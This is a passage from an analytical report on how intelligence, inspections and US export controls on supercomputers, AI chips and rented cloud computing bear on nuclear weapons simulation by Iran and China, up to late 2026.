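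Blanc was also right that nobody had produced a credible charge of a violation. But the tools he described did not last. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

### New suspicions in 2024

In about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence services learned that Iranian scientists were doing computer modelling that could be useful for nuclear weapons. Officials did not know the purpose of the modelling, and they disagreed, both within and between the two governments, about how important it was. Some were worried, while others called it a "blip" that reflected no change in Iranian policy, according to Axios' *U.S. and Israel assessing new intelligence about Iran nuclear models* (2024). An American official said Iran was still not doing the main work needed for a device it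 could test.

In June the Biden administration sent Iran a private warning. Iran replied with explanations and denied working on a weapon. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported in July that the exchange, along with other information, had eased some of the concern. Yaakov Nagel, a former Israeli national security adviser, told Axios that several dozen scientists were working on the technical steps towards a bomb "under an academic umbrella" and pushing the limits of experiments that have civilian uses. He said that Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, had avoided formally approving the work so he could deny it. American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Khamenei had given no order to build a weapon.

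The exchange shows one way governments can deal with suspicious modelling when inspectors have little access. It let Iran explain itself and perhaps discouraged further work. But the public doesn't know what the scientists were simulating or what Iran said about it, so it can't judge whether anyone broke Section T.

### The survey of 157 papers

If the work was being done as academic research, some of it might appear in academic journals. *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright, September 2024) surveyed several hundred recent Iranian scientific publications and examined 157 closely. These papers were chosen because they discussed technology relevant to building weapons, with an emphasis on computer modelling. The study focused on work done after the deal took effect in 2016.

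They concluded that Iran was disregarding the ban on modelling and likely violating it. In their view, Iran had spread weapons research across many institutions and described it as civilian work or conventional arms research. They found that Iranian scientists could modify open-source programs, improve them with experimental results and run simulations on supercomputers. Some of the work came from people and places with known links to the old weapons programme, but new university departments had also joined in. The three researchers thought this might be a way to make the effort harder to detect.

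Their suspicion has a historical basis. The IAEA had already found openly published Iranian papers that resembled secret weapons studies, and Iran had given inspectors explanations that did not fit the evidence, notably about Parchin. A government that wanted to keep its weapons skills alive without an obvious programme might well encourage relevant work at universities.

But the researchers looked for modelling "potentially relevant to nuclear weapons development", which is a broader category than the models Section T bans, those that simulate a nuclear explosive device. A paper on how a metal behaves under high pressure may be relevant to a weapon without simulating one. To show a violation, a critic would need at least one calculation that recognisably modelled a nuclear explosive, or strong evidence that someone had used the published work for such a calculation.

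Iranian scientists also have ordinary reasons to write these papers. Iran has a nuclear power station at Bushehr, a large oil industry that uses explosives in wells, and an army that wants better shells and armour. Its universities train physicists and engineers, who need thesis problems. Gorwitz and his co-authors knew of such explanations and regarded many of them as cover stories. Some may be, but if an innocent explanation counts as a sign of concealment, it is hard to imagine a paper that would count in Iran's favour.

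The researchers mention no comparison group in their summary, and this matters more than the number of papers. Scientists in Turkey, Brazil and South Korea also study shock waves, neutrons and high explosives. If a search of their journals found a similar share of suspicious papers, the Iranian papers would be weak evidence of a secret programme. The 157 papers also cannot be used to estimate how common such work is in Iran, because the researchers chose them for their relevance.

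A small calculation shows why the comparison is necessary. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that Iran is simulating a weapon. If a country with a secret programme is twice as likely to produce such a set of papers as a similar country without one, the odds become 2 to 4, or a chance of about 33 per cent. If both are equally likely to produce it, the chance stays at 20 per cent, however many papers there are. Nothing in the summary helps a reader choose between these cases.

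The links to known weapons scientists are better evidence, but they also need care. The researchers regard SPND, a defence research organisation that grew out of the AMAD Plan, as central to any weapons effort. But they also quote an Iranian defence ministry spokesman who said SPND had contracts with 100 universities, so a connection to SPND does not show that a project is nuclear. A close match between a paper and a secret document, like the one the IAEA found, would be much stronger evidence.

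A stronger study would take papers from Iran and several comparable countries, remove the authors' names and affiliations, and ask weapons specialists to rate them. The survey makes a reasonable case that Iran has people who could simulate parts of a weapon if the government asked them to. It doesn't show that they have done so, and "likely violating" is too strong a conclusion.

### The strikes of June 2025

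Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in later that month. Before the attacks the two governments shared intelligence on possible weapons work, including advanced computer modelling, experiments with explosives and gatherings of nuclear scientists. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, American analysts wanted more conclusive signs that Iran was building a weapon, while the Israelis preferred to act on early warning.

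The Israeli case also included a report that the scientists had sped up their work and were about to meet the commanders of Iran's missile force, according to The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war*. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on 17 June that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Modelling was only one item in the intelligence, and it is not publicly known how much it influenced Israel's decision.

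Israel's first targets included scientists as well as buildings. It killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. If Iran was simulating weapons, losing experienced people may have set the work back more than losing computers, which it could replace. Programs and data are easy to copy and hide, so they may survive the bombing of a laboratory.

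### Inspection and legal force in late 2026

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew to be operating, and ended most inspections. Iran has not let the IAEA back into the bombed sites. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. That war lasted more than three months, until the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 14 June that opened 60 days of negotiations.

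In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. The only Iranian site that inspectors have visited since the June 2025 war is the Bushehr power station, most recently in September, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Grossi has said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs. At a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

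IAEA inspectors do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared to them in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A computer model would be much harder to find. It is also less urgent to find than highly enriched uranium, which Iran would need most for a first bomb. Evidence of modelling is more likely to come from informants than from inspectors. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran has complained to the IAEA about the offer.

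Section T probably no longer has legal force, and its force was always limited. The deal's nuclear commitments were voluntary, as Blanc noted in 2017. In Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council endorsed the deal and urged its full implementation but did not order Iran to carry it out. Iran's main reason to comply was to gain sanctions relief and avoid losing it.

Britain, France and Germany have now carried out that threat. They accused Iran of violating the deal, and UN sanctions returned in September 2025. Their accusation concerned the deal as a whole, and no international body has ever ruled that Iran broke the ban on models. In the Western view, the Security Council's older resolutions on Iran apply again. These do not mention computer models, but the one from 2010 requires Iran to give the IAEA prompt access to any sites, equipment, people and documents it asks for. This is in some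 ways more useful than Section T for investigating modelling, because the evidence would be in documents and people's memories, but Iran is not complying with the requirement.

Iran holds that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions expired on 18 October 2025, according to *واکنش ایران به نشست شورای امنیت* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Iran. Russia and China also argue that all UN measures against Iran have ended. On 17 September 2026 they ended independent monitoring of the sanctions, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). A lawyer could argue that Section T survives because it has no expiry date. But the United States left the deal eight years ago, Iran says the deal's limits have lapsed, and no inspector is checking whether Iran observes them.

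The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, and in November Iran said it would resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed. A new agreement could restore the ban on models, but Iran would expect economic relief in return. The split in the Security Council makes that relief harder to deliver, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). For now, governments that want to limit Iranian weapons simulations depend on their own intelligence services and on export rules that restrict which computers and chips Iran can buy.

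## 2015 to 2026: from supercomputer bans to AI chip thresholds

Since 2015, China has been the main target of American rules on fast computers and chips. In 2014 it had the world's fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-2, which the military's National University of Defense Technology had built in Guangzhou from tens of thousands of Intel processors. Its operators planned to upgrade it with newer Intel processors, but in August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence to ship them, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* (Burt, 2015) reported in April 2015 that the government had turned down Intel's application.

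By then officials had also put the university and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), said that Tianhe-2 and the older Tianhe-1A were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The bureau published no evidence, and the listing rules required only "reasonable cause to believe". "Nuclear explosive activities" is a broad legal term, so outsiders cannot tell what work the officials had in mind. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and stopped testing them in 1996, so its scientists very likely simulate them on some computer.

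The university's engineers designed their own accelerator chip, the Matrix-2000, to replace the older Intel ones. The new chip nearly doubled the machine's peak speed to 95 petaflops (Feldman, 2017, *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*). The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) attributes the chip to the American ban. But another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, had already taken first place in the world ranking in June 2016 with processors designed in China, so its designers must have started well before the ban. The ban probably delayed one upgrade and gave China another reason to keep developing its own processors, much as the Cray dispute had in India.

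The university also kept buying American goods under another name and at four addresses that were not on the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). In April 2021 BIS listed seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations, including the national centre in Shenzhen. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called supercomputing vital for "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021).

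### American chips in China's weapons institute

The China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons institute, has been on the American blacklist since 1997. In January 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that the institute had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020. The newspaper also found at least 34 of the institute's research papers from the previous decade that mentioned using American chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven of the papers were related to maintaining nuclear weapons.

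The institute bought the chips from resellers in China, some as parts of complete computers. Many went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of moving liquids and gases, according to Greek City Times (2023). That field includes modelling nuclear explosions, but also aircraft and pumps.

Resale gets around the controls because the first sale is usually legal. A manufacturer can ship ordinary processors to a Chinese distributor without a licence, and the distributor can sell them to a dealer with no link to the manufacturer. The dealer needs an American licence to sell them to a buyer on the Entity List, even inside China, but that sale never crosses a border and American officials have little power over Chinese dealers. Intel also cannot track every chip it makes by the million, as Cray could track each of its machines in the 1980s.

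The papers show that the blacklist did not keep American chips out of the institute, but they are much weaker evidence of what the chips contributed. The institute reviews papers for secrecy before publication, so the 34 probably don't include its most important weapons calculations. The count may therefore be far too low, but the published work might also have gone equally well on other chips. Maintaining an existing warhead is also different from designing a new one. The inference from these papers is still stronger than the one researchers drew from Iranian papers in 2024, because nobody disputes that this institute designs nuclear weapons.

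### The October 2022 rule

The American government then stopped relying mainly on lists of customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve its calculations for designing and testing weapons, including nuclear ones, and referred to the "computational loads necessary to model nuclear explosions". It also gave military planning, electronic warfare and the surveillance of Chinese citizens as reasons for the controls.

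The officials admitted that existing controls often depended on what a supplier knew. China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which goods were for weapons. The new rule therefore relied more on the properties of machines and chips.

One part of the rule covers supercomputers, which it defines as systems with a theoretical speed of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. Anyone who knows that a covered item will go into such a machine in China needs a licence, which BIS normally refuses. The volume limit presumably separates a single, closely connected computer from servers spread over a large site. It also means the same processors could count as a supercomputer in one building but not in another.

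The definition does not depend on the machine's purpose, so it applies equally to a weather centre and a weapons laboratory. The exporter still has to know where the part is going, which is hard with ordinary processors.

Another part of the rule put advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, on the control list. A seller needs a licence to send these to China whatever the customer wants them for. BIS expected about 1,600 more licence applications a year from the listed chips and computers, but only five from the new end-use control, which covers both supercomputers and chip factories. Both parts also apply to goods made in other countries with certain American technology or software. BIS explained that foreign factories make many of the supercomputer parts that are based on American technology.

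### How the rules score an AI chip

The 2022 chip control combined a limit on processing speed with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its chips with slower connections. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the controls. BIS dropped the connection test and based the new thresholds on total processing performance, or TPP:

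TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Most chips can work with numbers of several bit lengths, and a chip's score is the highest it reaches at any of them. Manufacturers often advertise a doubled speed for matrices with many zero entries, but the formula excludes this doubling.

BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. This stops a company from avoiding the limit by selling several small, advanced chips in place of one large one. The control list has two tiers:

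| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The lower tier covers chips for data centres. The 2023 rule let exporters ship some chips just below the main threshold after notifying the government, and it exempted some chips for consumer products, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that the licence requirement also applies to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even when they operate elsewhere.

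In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on export licences for China without changing the control list. BIS had previously refused applications by default, but it now considers each one on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, which is more than three times the level at which a chip needs a licence.

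### Why APP and TPP disagree

TPP is high for chips that are good at AI, while the older measure, APP, counts only 64-bit speed, multiplied by 0.3 for most processors. The Livermore weapons laboratory used thousands of Nvidia's V100 chips, which date from 2017, in Sierra, its supercomputer before El Capitan. A V100 reaches 7.8 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, so its APP is 7.8 × 0.3 = 2.34. Its best low-precision speed is 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 125 × 16 = 2,000.

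Nvidia's B300 AI chip reaches only about 1.3 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, so its APP is 1.3 × 0.3 = 0.39. But it can do about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The B300 therefore has 30 times the V100's TPP but only one-sixth of its APP.

The table adds the MI325X and the LX2, the Chinese processor in LineShine, which currently leads the supercomputer ranking. The LX2's speeds come from *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), and the other chips' speeds come from the manufacturers' specifications. All four APP scores use the 0.3 weight.

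| Chip | 64-bit speed (teraflops) | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 2,000 |
| LX2 | 60.3 | 18 | 7,700 |
| MI325X | 163 | 49 | 20,900 |
| B300 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 60,000 |

The V100 is below every threshold for AI chips, since its performance density is only about 2.5. The B300 is far above them. A Chinese buyer may get a licence for the MI325X, which has well over a hundred times the B300's 64-bit speed and is closely related to the chips in El Capitan. The applicant must still certify that the sale does not break the controls on customers and uses, so a known weapons laboratory should be refused. But if the aim were to limit traditional weapons simulation, it would make little sense to favour sales of the MI325X over the B300.

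The supercomputer definition deals with this problem better because it uses longer numbers, with thresholds of 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. Dongarra puts each LineShine cabinet at about 31 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, so four cabinets would qualify. Reaching the 64-bit threshold would take about 77,000 B300s, which would hardly fit in the volume the definition allows. But fewer than 3,000 would reach the 32-bit threshold, so a large AI cluster can count as a supercomputer even if it is slow at 64-bit work.

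### Getting 64-bit answers from AI chips

Chip designers cut 64-bit hardware because it takes up space and power that most of their customers would rather use for AI. The area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and a common type of 8-bit number has four, so one 64-bit multiplier takes up about as much room as 175 of these 8-bit multipliers (53² ÷ 4²). Nvidia's B200 chip could run at about 40 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic. In its successor, the B300, Nvidia removed nearly all of that capacity and increased the 4-bit speed.

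The Ozaki scheme recovers some of the lost speed by splitting long numbers into short pieces. Splitting 53 digits into pieces of four gives 14 pieces, so multiplying two numbers piece by piece takes 196 small multiplications. About half of these can be skipped because their results are too small to affect the answer. The B300 does about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so by this rough calculation it might manage at most 50 teraflops of emulated 64-bit arithmetic. That would be about 40 times its own 64-bit speed, but still less than the H200 gets without emulation.

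Measurements on other chips show that such gains are possible. In 2025 Katsuhisa Ozaki, after whom the scheme is named, and two colleagues tested a newer version on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. The card's normal 64-bit speed is about 1.3 teraflops, but emulation reached 7.4 to 9.8. On the GH200, a data centre chip with good 64-bit hardware, they measured 57 to 80 teraflops, at best a modest improvement.

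Another method solves most of a problem in low precision and then corrects the answer. The computer finds a rough solution to a large set of equations, uses 64-bit arithmetic to measure how far off that solution is, and solves for a correction. It repeats this until the answer is about as accurate as one computed entirely in 64-bit arithmetic. The HPL-MxP benchmark measures the gain in speed. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops on it, 9.2 times its ordinary score, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine, which has no separate AI accelerators, gained a factor of 3.6. The largest gain was a factor of 24.4, by a machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank.

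These figures overstate how well AI hardware would run real simulations, because the benchmark uses a dense set of equations in which errors are easy to correct. On the benchmark that imitates the memory access of real simulations, El Capitan reaches only 17.4 petaflops, about a thousandth of its HPL-MxP score. This fits AMD researchers' estimate that the Ozaki scheme suits less than a tenth of scientific computing.

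Programmers can also limit shorter numbers to the parts of a calculation where they do no harm. Dongarra describes a turbulence simulation on LineShine that stores its data as 32-bit numbers but uses 64-bit arithmetic for the critical steps. Whether such techniques work depends on the problem, and someone has to check that the rounding errors stay small, which is easier with good test data. An AI chip therefore has some use for traditional simulation, but a buyer with a choice would usually want different hardware.

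### Do AI thresholds restrain weapons simulation?

LineShine, a supercomputer at the Shenzhen centre that the United States blacklisted in 2021, is the best evidence that China can get 64-bit computing power despite the controls. Its theoretical peak is about 2.7 exaflops, 27 times the speed in the American definition of a supercomputer, and it is nearly as energy-efficient as El Capitan. In November, TOP500 (2026) listed no other new big system from China, but Chinese centres stopped submitting their machines in 2023, so the ranking is a poor guide to how many big systems the country has.

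Dongarra lists LineShine's uses as climate prediction, drug discovery, research on earthquakes and aircraft, and other civilian research. No public evidence links it to weapons work. The machine is also not proof that China no longer needs foreign technology, because the processor's manufacturer and production process are undisclosed.

Experts who spoke to Reuters drew a different lesson from LineShine. It contains no advanced AI chips, probably because American rules still keep the tools for making them from China, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California said that China wanted to convince the world that the controls were useless "by hoping we ignore the details". He has a point that the controls still matter for AI, but weapons laboratories have traditionally needed the kind of computing that LineShine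 is good at.

China may also have had enough computing for much of this work before any of these rules existed. In 1999 the Cox committee thought that complete three-dimensional weapon models would need at least a million MTOPS, very roughly one teraflop. On paper, a single V100 is several times faster than that. American laboratories now run far more detailed models, so extra speed is still useful, but it probably matters more for the detail of the results and the number of cases scientists can try than for whether they can simulate a weapon at all.

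The AI thresholds may therefore do something to limit weapons simulation, but they are not well designed for it. They may make large modern machines more expensive for China, and they could matter more if weapons scientists come to rely on machine learning. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment probably have a larger effect, because a factory that cannot make advanced AI chips also struggles to make other advanced processors. Nobody has published evidence that either measure has delayed a Chinese weapons calculation. The government may have such evidence, but the 2022 rule cites only China's intentions, its nuclear build-up and the earlier Entity List decisions.

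### Why governments keep counting operations

In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that limits on computing survive because they suit the way officials already enforce export controls. An agency can write a threshold, license shipments and inspect equipment, but it finds intentions and uses much harder to measure. Over time, Gupta and Reddie say, officials began to treat the amount of computing as the danger itself.

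Their paper is mainly about AI. They point out that the Ukrainian military uses small models on chips about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies have trained leading models on chips that complied with American rules. A threshold can miss dangerous systems and catch harmless ones. Thresholds for simulation have much the same problem, as the V100 and the B300 show.

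They also think that a rule without a clear definition of the harm is easy to bargain away. The January 2026 policy gives this view some support. It requires checks on customers, but it also requires that exports not delay American orders and that shipments to China not exceed half of those to American customers. The last two conditions protect the supply of chips in the United States and are unrelated to what a Chinese customer could simulate. Siwen Cremean, a law student and former Marine Corps officer, argues in *AI Export Controls* (2025) that hardware controls bring limited benefits and may be counterproductive, partly because foreign countries develop their own hardware. The Matrix-2000 is an example of such hardware.

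Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by an AI system's intended use or its demonstrated abilities. They concede that intent is hard to prove, and would test abilities with regularly updated benchmarks. Such tests could work for an AI model that evaluators can query, but would work less well for simulation, because a processor has no weapons ability to test until someone gives it a program and data, and a weapons laboratory will not show those to an inspector.

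The main argument for thresholds is that they can be applied without knowing who the final buyer is. A manufacturer can calculate a chip's TPP before selling it, and the January policy requires an independent American laboratory to check samples. A customer's honesty can't be tested in the same way, and the weapons institute's purchases show how badly a control can fail when it depends on knowing the final buyer. Smugglers can still evade a threshold, but advanced AI chips are easier to control than the office computers of the 1990s because they come from very few companies and factories.

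Those are good reasons to use thresholds, but they do not justify the particular numbers. If BIS wants to limit weapons simulation, it should also consider a chip's 64-bit speed and its speed on memory-heavy work when reviewing licences. This would not require a new threshold, because applicants already have to submit detailed specifications. It would also hurt Chinese climate scientists and engineers, who want the same chips, and it would be less effective because China has its own processors. The January policy also requires applicants to list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts chips for data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

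## 2009 to 2026: rented computing power and the problem of seeing what it computes

The United States let Chinese customers rent fast computers and chips for most of the time that it restricted their sale to China. In January 2009 BIS, the Commerce Department's export agency, issued an opinion that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing. Grid computing pools machines at different sites, while in cloud computing a company rents out time on its own machines over the internet. BIS reaffirmed this opinion in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

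On this view, an export meant sending someone a machine, a program or controlled information. A customer in Shanghai who ran a calculation on a computer in Virginia received only the results, so a data centre could let foreigners use a computer remotely without the licence it would have needed to ship it to them. BIS likewise let foreigners use commercial or dual-use software that companies hosted on American servers, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States and Japan had required foreign buyers of supercomputers to keep Soviet-bloc scientists from using them.

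The opinion did not allow a company to help a weapons programme knowingly. Besides controlling exports, Commerce Department rules now forbid Americans to provide services that they know will help most foreign countries develop nuclear explosives. Sanctions prohibit almost all services to Iran and North Korea, whatever their purpose. The nuclear end-use control also applies to a chip sent to a foreign data centre if the seller knows that someone will use it for weapons work.

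All of these controls except the sanctions depend on knowledge of the customer's work, and a cloud company often knows less about that than a computer dealer does. The rules on Americans' conduct also do not bind a Malaysian company that rents out American chips in Malaysia.

Chinese AI companies came to rely on such rentals. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, sold them remote access to American AI chips. As late as May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

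### The rule of November 2026

Further notice came on 16 November in a 132-page rule that took effect three days later without prior public consultation. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (American officials now write "super intelligence" for AI, on the president's orders.) A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this before, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

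The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced AI chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, are under such an embargo, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), a score calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the bit length of its numbers. BIS considers each application on its merits.

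Several provisions make the threshold harder to avoid. An operator cannot stay under it by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, because the rule counts the combined computing power of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster, another law firm, explains that these are sites whose networks let them work as a single whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later switches to renting them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence then. The rule also applies to chips built into foreign-made servers, because exporters cannot use the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content.

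Data centres that already supplied this much computing to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for an American-owned company. BIS thinks the risk that someone will pass the chips on is unusually high in these countries.

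Data centres do not need a licence for commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The licence requirement otherwise depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing it gets, but this exception depends on what the customer does with the chips. An operator that relies on it therefore has to know, for example, that a Chinese retailer is actually using the chips to recommend products.

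### How many chips the threshold allows

An Nvidia H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800) would reach the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for two other chips and gives each group's theoretical speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Number that reaches 12,000,000 TPP | Combined 64-bit speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 760 | 51 |
| MI325X | about 570 | 93 |
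| B300 | 200 | 0.26 |

A Chinese company could therefore rent more than 500 of AMD's MI325X chips without putting the data centre over the threshold, provided the centre had few other customers from the listed countries. Together, the chips would be almost as fast on paper as the upgraded version of China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer. The United States had blacklisted the slower original version over suspected nuclear weapons work. The threshold also limits only speed, so a customer could run a calculation for months.

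Weapons simulations could easily fit below this level. The rated speed of a single MI325X is far above the minimum that the Cox committee estimated in 1999 for a complete three-dimensional weapon model. The rule also applies only to chips that the control list classes as advanced. A data centre could rent a Chinese company a hall full of Nvidia V100s, which the Livermore weapons laboratory used in its previous supercomputer, without needing a licence under this rule.

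The list of countries also corresponds poorly to which countries have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel have them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none is under an American arms embargo.

The rule's purpose helps explain these gaps. BIS wants to stop companies from training and running advanced AI models, and it gives "more effective weapons of mass destruction" as one example of what such models might help develop. It doesn't mention weapons laboratories renting computers for traditional simulation, perhaps because officials think it unlikely. A laboratory that did so would send its secrets to a foreign company's machines, which an intelligence service might be watching. China has fast computers of its own and little reason to take that risk. Renting would make more sense for effects simulation or unclassified studies of materials, or for a country without good computers.

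### Supporters and industry

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had long exploited. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The House had already passed a bill on remote access, and that bill was worrying Chinese AI companies before the rule appeared, according to the International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026).

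Supporters rightly argue that banning the sale of a chip to a company achieves little if the company can use the same chip over the internet. But Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article in the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Those would at least be easier for American officials to inspect than data centres in Malaysia.

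Companies' main worry is legal risk. Nvidia warned customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of what BIS wrote about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. It suggests that companies comment on the level of the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. It also advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

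The rule quickly affected the AI business. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for such projects. The rule's effect on weapons simulation is probably small, because operators have to find out who owns their customers, but only those that claim the exception have to find out what the customers compute.

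### Recognising a program from outside

A provider can see how many processors a job uses and for how long, and can measure its network traffic, memory use and electricity use, all without opening the customer's files. Inferring the kind of job from such signs is called workload classification. Computing centres want it for routine purposes such as scheduling jobs efficiently and catching people who mine cryptocurrency on university machines.

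Network traffic can help identify a program because programs divide up their work in different ways. A simulation divided into blocks sends most of its messages between neighbouring blocks, while some other methods need every processor to exchange data with every other. *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (Whalen, Peisert and Bishop, 2013) trained machine-learning models on hundreds of gigabytes of communication logs from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, covering 29 scientific programs, and the models could tell the programs apart well.

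In *Identifying HPC Codes via Performance Logs and Machine Learning* (2013), DeMasi, Samak and Bailey identified programs from performance summaries of real users' jobs at a computing centre. Their method was right more than 93 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose above 97 per cent when the method could label jobs that matched no known program as "other".

Ates, Tuncer and colleagues used a wider range of measurements, including processor and memory use, in *Taxonomist* (2018). They tested their system on 11 scientific test programs, cryptocurrency miners and six months of users' jobs from a working supercomputer, and reported nearly perfect results.

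Electricity is the least intrusive of these signals, because a provider can measure it at the power supply without installing anything on the customer's machine. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert measured the power use of a rack of computers at the Berkeley laboratory while it ran scientific test programs. At best, when they tried to detect a particular program, about 95 per cent of their identifications were right (precision), and they found about 95 per cent of the runs they were looking for (recall).

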